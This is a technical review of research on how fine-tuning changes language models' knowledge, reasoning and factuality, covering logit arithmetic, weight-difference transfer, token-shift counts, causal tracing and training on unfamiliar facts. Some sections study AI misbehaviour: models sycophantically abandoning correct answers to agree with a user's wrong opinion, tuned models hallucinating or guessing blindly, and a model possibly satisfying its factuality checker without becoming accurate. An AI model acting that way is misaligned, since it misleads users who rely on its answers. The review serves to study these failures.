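Reasoning models write out long solutions in which they try different approaches, check results and go back to correct mistakes. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, transferred this behaviour from a small model to a large one, a method they call ThinkLogit. It uses the proxy-tuning formula, $B+(t-b)$, with these models:

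| Logits | Model | Role |
|---|---|---|
| $B$ | Qwen2.5-32B | large base model |
| $t$, added | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | small model tuned on solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 |
| $b$, subtracted | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | the mathematics model from which the small tuned model started |

Average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 35.0% for the large base model to 42.5%, a relative gain that Zhang and colleagues report as 21.5%. With a small model they had trained further to suit the large one, the average was 43.5%, a relative gain of 24.2%.

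| Benchmark | 1.5B tuned | 32B base | ThinkLogit | ThinkLogit, further trained | 32B tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 22.1 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 21.7 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 (mathematics) | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 76.9 |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 58.5 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 42.4 | 55.6 |
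| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 52.4 | 75.4 |

ThinkLogit averages 0.35 on Mitchell and colleagues' normalised scale. The larger base model closed 48% of the gap on GPQA Diamond and 46% on LiveCodeBench, but only 21% on AIME 2024 and 2% on AIME 2025. The AIME figures are unreliable because each year's exam has only 30 problems.

None of the six benchmarks tests recall. GPQA Diamond comes closest, with 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The small tuned model scored little better than guessing on it, so a base model with more scientific knowledge plausibly helped. But the questions also require reasoning, and the scores don't separate the effect of knowledge from that of reasoning.

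ThinkLogit can produce correct answers that neither the small tuned model nor the large base model gives alone. In one algebra problem, the small model answered 100 and the large one 55. The combination dropped an approach that wasn't working, rechecked its equations and reached the correct answer, 15. Changing one word can start this kind of correction. In the paper's illustration, the large base model would continue with "Now" or "We", but adding the tuning difference makes "Wait" the most likely word.

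The word "Wait" isn't enough by itself, however. In Zhang and colleagues' first version of the paper, forcing the base model to continue with "Wait" whenever it tried to stop lowered its AMC score from 57.2% to 49.1%. The strength of the tuning difference also mattered a great deal:

| Strength $\alpha$ | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 57.2% |
| 0.5 | 36.6% |
| 1 | 62.2% |
| 1.5 | 41.9% |

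Adding half the tuning difference gave a much worse result than adding none or all of it. At each token, $\alpha=0.5$ shifts the log-odds exactly half as far as full tuning does, but a solution thousands of tokens long doesn't improve in the same proportion. The half-tuned model may have begun long solutions without reliably checking and finishing them. Scores at intermediate strengths are therefore a poor guide to how much of an ability the tuning difference contains.

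Longer reasoning also gave the model more opportunities to contradict itself. In a game where players remove one or four tokens from a pile, ThinkLogit correctly worked out that a player facing 21 tokens can win. It then listed 21 among the losing positions, which hid the pattern it needed to solve the problem. This error has a different cause from a wrong birthplace, since the correct information was already in the text.

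Zhang and colleagues also replaced the 1.5B tuned model with a 7B one while keeping the 32B base model. Accuracy rose from 22.5% to 35.8% on AIME 2024 and from 62.2% to 69.9% on AMC. The tuning difference for reasoning must therefore depend strongly on size, or on how well the small model learned from its training. The table doesn't include results for the 7B model alone, so the 32B model's contribution is unknown.

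### Training the small model to suit the large one

In ordinary proxy-tuning, the small model has no information about which answers the large model already gets right. Zhang and colleagues provided some of this information by collecting 10,000 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, in which one model was right and the other wrong, and training the small model to prefer the correct solution. This discouraged changes to the large model's correct solutions and strengthened the small model's corrections when the large model was wrong.

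This raised the average from 42.5% to 43.5%. The gain came mainly from mathematics. The programming score fell by 1.7 points, which the researchers attribute to training only on mathematics.

Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, argue that ordinary proxy-tuning often achieves little because the small model can't use the large model's knowledge during training. They build on an earlier method, Consistent Proxy Tuning, which includes the large model in the training objective. Instead of adjusting the small model until $t$ alone gives the right answers, it adjusts the small model until

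$$t+\alpha\,(B-b)$$

gives them. If the large model already answers a question correctly, there is little left for the small model to learn from it.

Training this way normally requires the large model's scores for every example, which is expensive when a company charges for each request. Xie and colleagues request scores for a small, varied sample and train a statistical model to predict the rest. When a prediction is too uncertain, they request the large model's score instead. They report that their method makes 1.38% as many requests as Consistent Proxy Tuning and reaches an average accuracy of 86.85%, compared with 55.92% for the untuned models.

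These methods make the formula more useful but less informative about where knowledge comes from. The difference $t-b$ becomes a correction for one particular large model, rather than what fine-tuning would have done to the small model on its own, and it can include answers that the large model never learned.

### Adding differences between parameters

Fine-tuning also changes a model's parameters, and developers can copy this change directly. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues subtracted the parameters of a base model from those of its tuned version and added the result to a newer or older base model of the same size:

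$$W_{\text{target}}+(W'_{\text{source}}-W_{\text{source}})$$

Here $W$ stands for all the parameters of a base model and $W'$ for those of its tuned version. The result is a single ordinary model, so generating text costs no more than usual. The researchers tried this with two versions of Llama, and included IFEval, a test of whether responses obey precise instructions:

| 8B model | IFEval | GSM8K | MMLU |
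|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 36.4 | 56.6 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 base plus the 3.0 difference | 83.3 | 79.8 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.1 tuned directly | 80.5 | 86.5 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.0 base | 34.5 | 55.6 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.0 base plus the 3.1 difference | 76.6 | 82.8 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.0 tuned directly | 76.6 | 81.1 | 64.9 |

Instruction-following transferred almost completely in both directions, while MMLU scores changed by only a few points. Adding the difference from Llama 3.0 lowered the MMLU scores of both base models, while adding the one from Llama 3.1 raised them. Meta's newer tuning evidently improved something that MMLU measures, which could be knowledge, reasoning or skill at taking exams.

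To find out when transfer works, the researchers used five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B. Three came from general pretraining, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps. Two came from a later stage with more scientific and mathematical text, after 6,000 and 12,000 steps of that stage. They tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and added each difference to the other four checkpoints. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the scores were:

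| Checkpoint | Untuned | With differences from other checkpoints | Tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (earliest) | 14.6 | 7.6 to 8.0 | 13.4 |
| 2 | 11.6 | 7.4 to 9.4 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 11.4 | 9.8 to 17.8 | 21.6 |
| 4 | 11.6 | 14.6 to 30.6 | 31.4 |
| 5 (latest) | 16.6 | 14.4 to 34.2 | 33.0 |

Adding the tuning difference from checkpoint 3 lowered checkpoint 1's score from 14.6% to 8.0%, and direct tuning didn't help checkpoint 1 on these problems either. Adding the difference from checkpoint 4 raised checkpoint 5's score to 34.2%, about the same as direct tuning. The researchers conclude that a base model must reach a certain level of ability before it can use transferred tuning. This makes sense if tuning mainly teaches a model to write solutions in steps, because a model that often gets the steps wrong gains little from writing more of them. By analogy, tuning that makes a model answer with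 a specific name should help only if the base model has stored the right name.

Ability can't be the whole explanation, though. Checkpoint 5 was the most able base model, but adding checkpoint 1's tuning difference to it lowered its GSM8K score from 65.5% to 19.6%. Direct tuning raised checkpoint 1's score from 13.2% to 45.1%, while the best transferred difference raised it to only 19.0%, so the model could learn more than the transfer provided. Transfer also worked best between models with similar parameters. The two latest checkpoints are only 6,000 steps apart, while the two earliest are 300,000 steps apart, so similarity may explain the success at the end of pretraining as much as ability does.

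Similarity matters because a network's logits don't change in proportion to its parameters. For a small change $\Delta$, the effect is approximately

$$f(W+\Delta)\approx f(W)+J(W)\,\Delta$$

where $f$ gives the logits and $J(W)$ describes how sensitive they are to each parameter. This sensitivity depends on the base model, so the same $\Delta$ can improve one model's logits and ruin another's. Combining only the outputs of intact networks avoids this problem. A difference that fails when added to an early checkpoint's parameters might therefore still work when added to its logits. Adding parameters also requires two models with exactly the same architecture, so it can't test what happens when the tuning comes from a smaller model.

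## Comparing base and tuned models token by token and layer by layer

Experiments with combined models measure tuning's effects through test scores, which can rise for many reasons. Comparing a base model with its tuned version on the same text shows more directly what tuning did to the model's knowledge. Researchers have looked at both the tokens the two models choose and the numbers inside their networks.

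### How often the chosen token changes

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had tuned models answer 1,000 requests with greedy decoding. At every position in an answer, they gave the base model the same request and the answer up to that point. They then ranked all tokens by the base model's probability and looked up the rank of the token the tuned model had chosen.

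| Rank under the base model | Name in the paper | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unshifted | 77.7% |
| 2 or 3 | marginal | 14.5% |
| 4 or lower | shifted | 7.8% |

The share of shifted tokens was slightly lower, 5% to 7%, for three pairs of 7B models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. The words that shifted most often were "However", "cannot", "Here" and "To", along with greetings, apologies and the start of "Remember". In one answer, the word "Chihuahua" and most of the details about the breed's size were at unshifted positions. The base model could write that answer itself once it had the opening "Thank you for asking! The". The base and tuned models also became more alike as an answer went on. After the first few tokens, the tuned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five.

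Lin, Ravichander and colleagues took this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. The figures are informative, but they are weaker evidence about facts than they seem, because at every position the base model continues text that the tuned model has already written. If a tokenizer splits "Chihuahua" into pieces, any model trained on text containing the word will complete it after the first piece. Many of the unshifted positions must be like this, with hardly any choice of next token.

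The categories can also hide a corrected fact. In the earlier invented example, the base model ranked "Sydney" first and "Canberra" second as the capital of Australia. If tuning moves "Canberra" to the top, the answer goes from false to true, but the position counts only as marginal. An unshifted token may be false in both models, or its probability may have risen from 40% to 90%, which matters a great deal for sampling. The list of frequently shifted words favours common words, as Liu and colleagues' list for proxy-tuning did. Measuring the shifts at the first token of each name, date and number would have been more informative.

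In one of the paper's examples, tuning apparently changed a factual answer. When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, the tuned Mistral model answered "No", while the untuned model, given a suitable prompt, correctly named Meta. The researchers suggest that the tuned model forgot the fact. Alternatively, it might have kept the fact but started its answer with the wrong word, because the rest of the sentence follows almost automatically after "No".

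The prompt in that example contained general instructions and three sample answers, about 1,000 tokens in all. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues used it to see how far an untuned model could get, with GPT-4 rating factual accuracy from 1 to 5:

| Model | Untuned, simple prompt | Untuned, with sample answers | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.14 | 4.16 | 4.26 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.78 | 4.65 | 4.54 |
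| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.50 | 4.29 |

Three sample answers can't supply many facts, so the higher ratings must come from what the base models had already stored, or from answers that were easier to rate well. The prompt raised the 7B model's rating by 1.02 points and the 70B model's by 0.87. With the sample answers, the 70B model scored 0.49 higher than the 7B model, so prompting a model to answer properly raised ratings about twice as much as making it ten times larger. But these are GPT-4's overall ratings of answers to general requests, and they don't measure recall.

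### When a few tokens decide the outcome

The small share of shifted tokens makes tuning look unimportant. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, tested whether this follows. The team studied models that reinforcement learning had trained to solve problems with checkable answers, mainly versions of Qwen2.5-32B. They compared the models' whole distributions instead of ranks, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

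$$\tfrac12 D(p_b\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D(p_t\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p_b+p_t)$$

Here $D$ is the KL divergence, and $p_b$ and $p_t$ are the base and tuned models' probabilities for the next token. The result is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and it can't exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69. On problems from the AIME mathematics exam, it was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for one tuned model and more than 98% for another.

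The team then had the base model write solutions, but replaced a small fraction of its tokens with tokens sampled from the tuned model. As they replaced more, accuracy rose until it had recovered the gain from tuning. Inserting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the tuned model's solutions lowered accuracy to the base model's level. So nearly all the benefit of tuning depended on a small minority of tokens.

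Tuning mostly moved probability between tokens that were already likely under the base model, but in one of the two models it also overrode some of the base model's confident predictions. The kind of word did not reliably predict where changes occurred. For example, "the" was among the most common tokens at strongly changed positions, yet the base and tuned versions agreed at most of its occurrences.

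These results are about reasoning, where one wrong step can ruin everything after it. They also depend on the type of training, and supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions. But facts are, if anything, more sensitive to single tokens. Based on the averages in Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, a 250-token answer contains about 20 shifted tokens and 36 marginal ones. If one of those 56 is the first token of a birthplace, tuning has changed whether the answer is true, but this would not be visible in the overall percentages.

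### Retraining only the output layer

Counting tokens can't distinguish a change of wording from a change in what the network works out. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate the two by retraining only the last step of the network. A language model passes text through a stack of layers that ends in a list of numbers, $h$, representing the context. The output layer is a matrix, $W$, that turns this list into a logit for every token. The researchers froze the rest of the base model and added a trainable correction, $\Delta$, to this matrix:

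$$z=(W+\Delta)\,h$$

They adjusted $\Delta$ until the corrected model's probabilities were as close as possible to the tuned model's on the same text. They used the tuned model's outputs as the target, instead of a new set of answers, so that the correction would not learn anything the tuned model lacked.

The correction can make "To find" more likely at the start of an answer, and it can respond to anything that $h$ already expresses in a simple form. It can't change how the earlier layers combine the words of a question or look up a fact, so any improvement it produces doesn't require changing those computations. The remaining gap between the corrected and tuned models is an upper limit on how much of the gain required changes to the earlier layers, since a better-trained correction might have closed more of the gap.

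The TruthfulQA scores below are the percentage of answers that were both true and informative.

| Model and test | Base | New output layer | Tuned | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, TruthfulQA | 34 | 66 | 68 | 94% |
| Llama 2 13B, TruthfulQA | 23 | 55 | 71 | 67% |
| Mistral 7B, TruthfulQA | 33 | 64 | 75 | 74% |
| Qwen 3B, TruthfulQA | 40 | 65 | 74 | 74% |
| Llama 2 7B, GSM | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 | 53% |
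| Llama 2 13B, GSM | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 | 62% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM | 22.4 | 27.7 | 44.0 | 25% |
| Qwen 3B, GSM | 63.8 | 67.0 | 72.3 | 38% |

In all four models, the new output layer recovered more of the gain on TruthfulQA than on GSM's arithmetic problems. This fits the idea that much of tuning's gain on TruthfulQA comes from denying popular claims more readily, which takes little new computation. Chen, Perin and colleagues describe TruthfulQA as knowledge-intensive and attribute the remaining gap to reasoning and the use of context. But the 7B Llama model scored higher than the 13B one both before and after the correction, which would be odd if the scores mainly reflected stored knowledge.

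The exact percentages are unreliable for two reasons. The researchers tested on only 100 TruthfulQA questions, so each score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The difference between 66 and 68 is well within that error, though the one between 55 and 71 is probably real. They also trained the correction on the benchmark's other 717 questions, so it could have learned that questions of this kind usually call for a denial, and it might have done less well on misconceptions from another source. An output layer is also large enough to store some associations between questions and answers, with about 131 million parameters in Llama 2 7B.

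In one arithmetic problem that the correction failed to fix, the task was to find the total cost of some pastries. The base model added up the three prices without multiplying by the quantities and answered $203. With the new output layer, it worked through the steps and correctly arrived at $204, $160 and $330, but gave their sum as $894 instead of the tuned model's correct $694. Even when given the tuned model's work up to that digit, the base model still gave "8" a higher probability than "6". The correction made the base model set out the solution like the tuned model, but couldn't fix the one digit that the answer depended on.

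This pattern held more generally. The base and tuned models differed most in the first ten or so tokens of a response. The new output layer removed nearly all of the difference there, but less of it later on. So the early changes that stand out in token counts are the easiest to reproduce, while the later ones more often need something that the base model's final layer doesn't contain.

### Passing the correction to a larger model

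The correction $\Delta$ is useless to another model, because each network has its own way of representing text in $h$. Logits are easier to transfer, since models in the same family share a vocabulary. Chen, Perin and colleagues therefore trained a second linear map, $M$, to predict the 7B model's tuning difference from its highest base logits:

$$t-b\approx M\,\mathrm{top}_k(b)$$

The function $\mathrm{top}_k$ keeps the $k$ highest logits and sets the rest to zero. The 13B base model was steered by applying the map $M$ to the top $k$ of its own logits $B$ and adding the result to $B$, which gives $B+M\,\mathrm{top}_k(B)$. Unlike up-scaling, this needs no small network at decoding time, and the large model's highest-scoring tokens determine how its logits change.

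This raised the 13B model's TruthfulQA score from 23% to 55%, the same score it reached with an output layer trained on the 13B model itself. Its GSM score rose from 6.6% to 16.8%, less than the 22.6% it reached with its own output layer. When the researchers used the map on the 7B model it came from, the TruthfulQA score rose only from 34% to 46%. They suggest that the larger model makes better use of the restyling.

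A fair part of the tuning difference therefore seems to follow general rules, such as replacing a heading symbol at the start of an answer with "To". These rules work in a larger model because they don't depend on the subject of the question. When an answer steered this way contains a correct fact, the fact most likely comes from the large base model. But the experiment didn't test recall, so it doesn't show how many of the larger model's facts appear in the steered answers.

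### Where stored facts are before and after tuning

Unlike these methods, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines how a network retrieves a fact, by copying numbers from one run of a model into another. The paper uses pairs of statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and asks the model to label each as TRUE or FALSE.

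The method, called causal tracing, has three steps:

1. Run the model on the true statement and save the list of numbers that each layer computes for each token.
2. Run it on the false statement and save the same numbers.
3. Run it on the false statement again, but replace one of these lists with the one from the true statement.

If the replacement moves the model's log-odds toward TRUE, that layer and token carry information about the fact. Repeating the third step for every layer and token maps where the information is.

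In Llama 3.1 8B, the important places were the subject, the object and the last token. The maps for the base model and Meta's tuned version correlated at 0.98 to 0.998 on seven sets of statements, one of which came from data that other developers had used to fine-tune the same base model. Mistral 7B gave similar results, except for one tuned version that couldn't do the task on negated Spanish translations and usually called false statements true.

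The measure makes this agreement look somewhat closer than it is. Du and colleagues set every effect in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, so places that are unimportant in both models match perfectly. At individual places, the maps differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Still, tuning doesn't seem to have moved these facts to a different part of the network.

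The researchers also transplanted numbers between the two models. Transplants from the base model into the tuned model almost always worked, but transplants in the other direction often failed. They conclude that tuning keeps and adapts the original representations of knowledge while also developing new ones. The new representations might contain new facts, or they might contain the same facts in a form that the base model's later layers can't use. This experiment can't distinguish between the two.

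It also tests only whether a model recognises a simple statement as true. A model that recognises Paris as a city in France may still fail to produce a less familiar name when asked for it.

### Directions for truth and refusal

Models also represent whether a statement is true. Du and colleagues averaged a model's internal activations over many true statements and subtracted the average over many false ones. The difference is a direction in activation space, and a statement's position along it predicts whether the statement is true.

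In the tuned model, the direction from the base model classified statements about as well as the tuned model's own direction. For statements about cities, it was correct 95.9% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the tuned model's. Across six sets of statements, the two differed by at most 4 percentage points. Adding the base model's direction to the tuned model's internal numbers also switched its answers between TRUE and FALSE about as effectively as adding the tuned model's own.

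The researchers used the same method to find a direction for refusing harmful requests in each model, then added each direction to the tuned model while it responded to harmless requests. The tuned model refused 100% of these requests with its own direction added, but only 8% with the base model's. Tuning had evidently built much of the mechanism for refusing, while leaving the one for recognising simple truths nearly unchanged. Declining to answer out of ignorance may work differently from refusing a harmful request, so this result is only indirect evidence, by analogy, that tuning controls abstention.

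Later research qualifies the finding about truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction learned from ordinary statements could also detect sycophantic lying. They recorded a model's answers to science and mathematics questions, then asked the same questions with an added message from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. They collected the cases where the model gave up its original answer to agree with the expert.

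Detection was measured by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen honest answer above a randomly chosen lie, where 0.5 is chance. Classifiers trained on ordinary true and false statements reached 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the tuned versions. So tuning may preserve the direction for simple facts but weaken its relation to what the model asserts under social pressure.

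Ying and colleagues could still train one classifier that worked on every type of statement they tried, so a general direction for truth exists. But steering a model along the most general direction slightly reduced its confidence in correct answers. Researchers can use a direction to tell whether a statement is true even if the model doesn't use that direction to choose its answer.

### The right answer and the user's opinion

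Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, traced this conflict to individual attention heads, the network components that move information from one token's position to another's. They used MMLU science questions that the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly on its own but incorrectly after a user stated a wrong opinion.

The researchers replaced the output of one head at a time with its output from the run without the opinion, and measured how much this restored the correct answer. An effect of 0 means no recovery and 1 means complete recovery. Some early heads mattered only when the user had stated an opinion, while a group of later heads mattered for selecting an answer in general. The researchers identified these later heads by swapping the letters of a right and a wrong option and looking for heads that made the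 model follow the right answer to its new letter.

They then repeated the analysis on the base model:

| | Early heads carrying the opinion | Late heads selecting the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of the strongest ten, base model | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Average effect of the strongest ten, tuned model | 0.116 | 0.118 |
| Slope of tuned against base effects, all heads in the group | 1.33 | 1.01 |
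| Heads in the top ten of both models | 7 | 9 |

A slope of 1 means that heads had the same effect before and after tuning. The slope for the late heads was almost exactly 1, while the early heads had become considerably stronger. The first two rows exaggerate the growth of the early heads, because the researchers picked the ten that were strongest in the tuned model. The slope avoids this problem because it covers all the early heads, and it still shows growth.

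The tuned model still had the correct answers. Switching off a single attention head that carried the user's opinion raised its accuracy by up to 44 percentage points when users stated wrong opinions, and lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by at most 6 points. Someone who saw only its answers to opinionated users might have wrongly concluded that tuning had damaged its knowledge.

Because the questions were multiple choice, the late heads only had to select from answers already in the prompt. Their stability is weaker evidence that tuning leaves recall unchanged when no options are given. The base model also lacks a chat format, so Chen, Ying and colleagues gave it the wrong answer as a bare statement. They used the same wording for the tuned model but kept its chat format, which may account for some of the difference. They made this comparison for only one pair of 8B models.

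If the result holds more widely, up-scaling should make a large base model defer more to wrong opinions, as tuning does to a small model, even when the large model has stored the right answer.

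## Experiments that change only the fine-tuning

Comparing a tuned model with its base model shows what one course of fine-tuning did. To find out how much fine-tuning matters for factuality, researchers have to fine-tune copies of the same model in different ways. The emulated fine-tuning experiment did not do this. In experiments that do, the copies can end up 17 points apart in accuracy on factual questions, and the number of false statements in a biography can fall by more than two thirds.

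The best current evidence comes from 2025 and 2026, and most of it concerns reinforcement learning. Rewarding correct answers makes a model much more reliable at recalling facts it previously recalled only occasionally. It does little for facts the model almost never gets right, and it can make the model abstain less. Earlier experiments with supervised fine-tuning still show most clearly that training can damage recall.

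### Training on facts the model hasn't learned

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used a base version of Google's PaLM 2 and simple questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out which answers the model had already stored, they asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four sample questions and answers. They collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers per prompt, or 170 answers per question, and sorted the questions by the results:

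| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | always correct | any | 24% |
| Maybe known | sometimes correct | any | 23% |
| Weakly known | never correct | sometimes correct | 17% |
| Unknown | never correct | never correct | 36% |

They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown questions, and trained the model to give the correct answer to every question. The test questions were about other facts, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

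The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the training set, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes the model reproduced every training answer, and the more unknown facts the set contained, the worse it did on new questions. Fifty passes through the known examples alone did little harm.

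A simple formula described the accuracy well:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and $u$ is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half of the training set is unknown, learning that half lowers accuracy by about 4 points. In the actual run, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

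Training on a single category gave more extreme results:

| Training questions | Test accuracy, best stopping point | Test accuracy, 50 passes | Highly known test questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After long training on unknown facts, the model failed on almost half of the questions it had originally answered correctly every time. Surprisingly, the best training set contained maybe-known facts, which the model recalled less reliably than highly known ones. Training on that set raised accuracy on other maybe-known facts to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known facts. All the sets had the same question-and-answer format, so learning the format can't explain the different results. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues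 agree with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis that pretraining supplies most of the knowledge, but they conclude that fine-tuning teaches more than style.

They propose that a model trained to give answers it has no basis for learns to do this in general. In support, they found that the model also got worse at seven kinds of question absent from the training set. Learning unknown locations, for example, could make it worse at naming founders. The effect on these seven kinds was smaller, with a coefficient of −3.0 compared with −8.3 for the kinds in the training set.

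Storing the new facts may instead have damaged parameters that hold old ones. Liu and colleagues suggested that proxy-tuning avoids this kind of interference. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites later work in which models became more likely to produce newly learned names even in irrelevant contexts, which looks more like interference than a habit of guessing.

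Gekhman, Yona and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know". This can't settle which explanation is right, because it removes both the unsupported answers and the new facts. But it does show recall and truthfulness moving in opposite directions. Multiplying their accuracy on the answered questions by the share that the model answered gives these results for the half-unknown training set:

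| Label for unknown facts | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, best stopping point | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Correct answer, 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know", best stopping point | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know", 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

The new labels cut wrong answers by more than half, but the model also abstained on some questions it could have answered, and recall fell by about 7 points at the best stopping point. All of these results come from one model.

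### What a model does when it has no answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what the model learns from such examples. If pretraining gave a network no connection between a question and its answer, fine-tuning can still reduce the training loss by teaching the network which responses usually follow questions of this sort. The best it can do is a single blind guess for all unfamiliar questions:

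$$P_{\text{blind}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}}L(P,s_i)$$

Here $L$ is the training loss and $s_i$ is the target response or reward for example $i$. In supervised fine-tuning, the blind guess is the mixture of responses to unfamiliar training questions. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would default to this guess whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B with the multiple-choice exam MMLU. In one training set, the correct letter was B for half of the unfamiliar questions and C for the other half, while familiar questions used all four letters equally. The tuned model still favoured the right letter on familiar test questions, but moved toward an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar. On TriviaQA, labelling the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know" made the model abstain on unfamiliar test questions.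 Giving the same number of those labels to randomly chosen questions made it abstain regardless of familiarity, so which questions get the label matters more than how many do.

Reinforcement learning produced the same effect through the reward. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. A blind guess among four options is then worth

$$0.25\times 2-0.75\times 3=-1.75$$

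The model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also carried a 3-point penalty, and increasingly abstained when abstaining had no penalty. Without that penalty, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model's chance of being right is above 60%.

This account explains how fine-tuning shapes a model's answers to questions it has stored nothing useful about. It doesn't explain why PaLM 2 also lost facts it had recalled reliably, unless training somehow made the model treat familiar questions as unfamiliar.

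### Preferring the more accurate of two answers

Teaching a model correct answers can evidently make it less factual. A month after the paper on emulated fine-tuning, some of its authors published a method that instead trains a model to prefer the more accurate of its own answers. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, had Llama 1 7B write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people, and several answers to each of six questions about 150 medical conditions. The researchers scored each text in one of two ways:

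- **Wikipedia:** the score was the text's FActScore, with a small model checking the claims.
- **Confidence:** GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, and Llama 1 7B answered it 20 times. The share of samples that gave the most common answer was the claim's score, and the text's score was the average over its claims.

They compared every pair of texts written for the same prompt, marked the higher-scoring text as preferred, and trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization. Ten biographies give 45 pairs per person. The confidence method assumes that correct answers tend to be more consistent than invented ones, and never checks whether a claim is true.

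The tests used other people and other medical conditions. The table gives the average number of correct and false statements per response:

| 7B model | Biographies: correct | Biographies: false | Medical: correct | Medical: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, supervised only | 13.8 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| Llama 1, Wikipedia pairs | 14.8 | 3.8 | 10.9 | 4.5 |
| Llama 1, confidence pairs | 10.6 | 2.9 | 12.3 | 6.9 |
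| Llama 2, supervised only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama 2, Wikipedia pairs | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama 2, confidence pairs | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| Llama 2 chat | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |

Compared with supervised training, the Wikipedia pairs reduced false statements in all four comparisons, by as much as 69%, and didn't reduce correct statements in any, so the improvement can't come simply from saying less. The confidence pairs had a more mixed effect. In the Llama 1 biographies, they removed most of the false statements but also almost a quarter of the correct ones, so part of that improvement came from saying less. The Llama 2 model trained on the Wikipedia pairs also said slightly less in its biographies than Meta's chat model, with 2 fewer correct statements and 4.4 fewer false ones.

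Tian and colleagues used the same kind of Wikipedia check as both the reward and the test, so the model might have learned to satisfy the checker without becoming more accurate. To test for this, they had people check the Llama 1 responses against Wikipedia. By the human count, the accuracy of the biographies rose from 58% to 85%, so most of the improvement appears to be real.

### FLAME and the cost of better training data

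If preferring accurate text helps, training on even more accurate text should help more. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, found that it does the opposite. They gave the Llama 2 7B base model access to retrieved documents, which made its biographies much more accurate, and then trained the same base model to write such biographies without the documents:

| Llama 2 7B | Correct statements | False statements | FActScore |
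|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with sample biographies | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1 |
| Base model with retrieved documents | 18.6 | 15.9 | 55.4 |
| Supervised, on its own biographies | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9 |
| Supervised, on biographies written with documents | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7 |
| Preference training, among its own biographies | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6 |
| Preference training, documents over its own | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5 |

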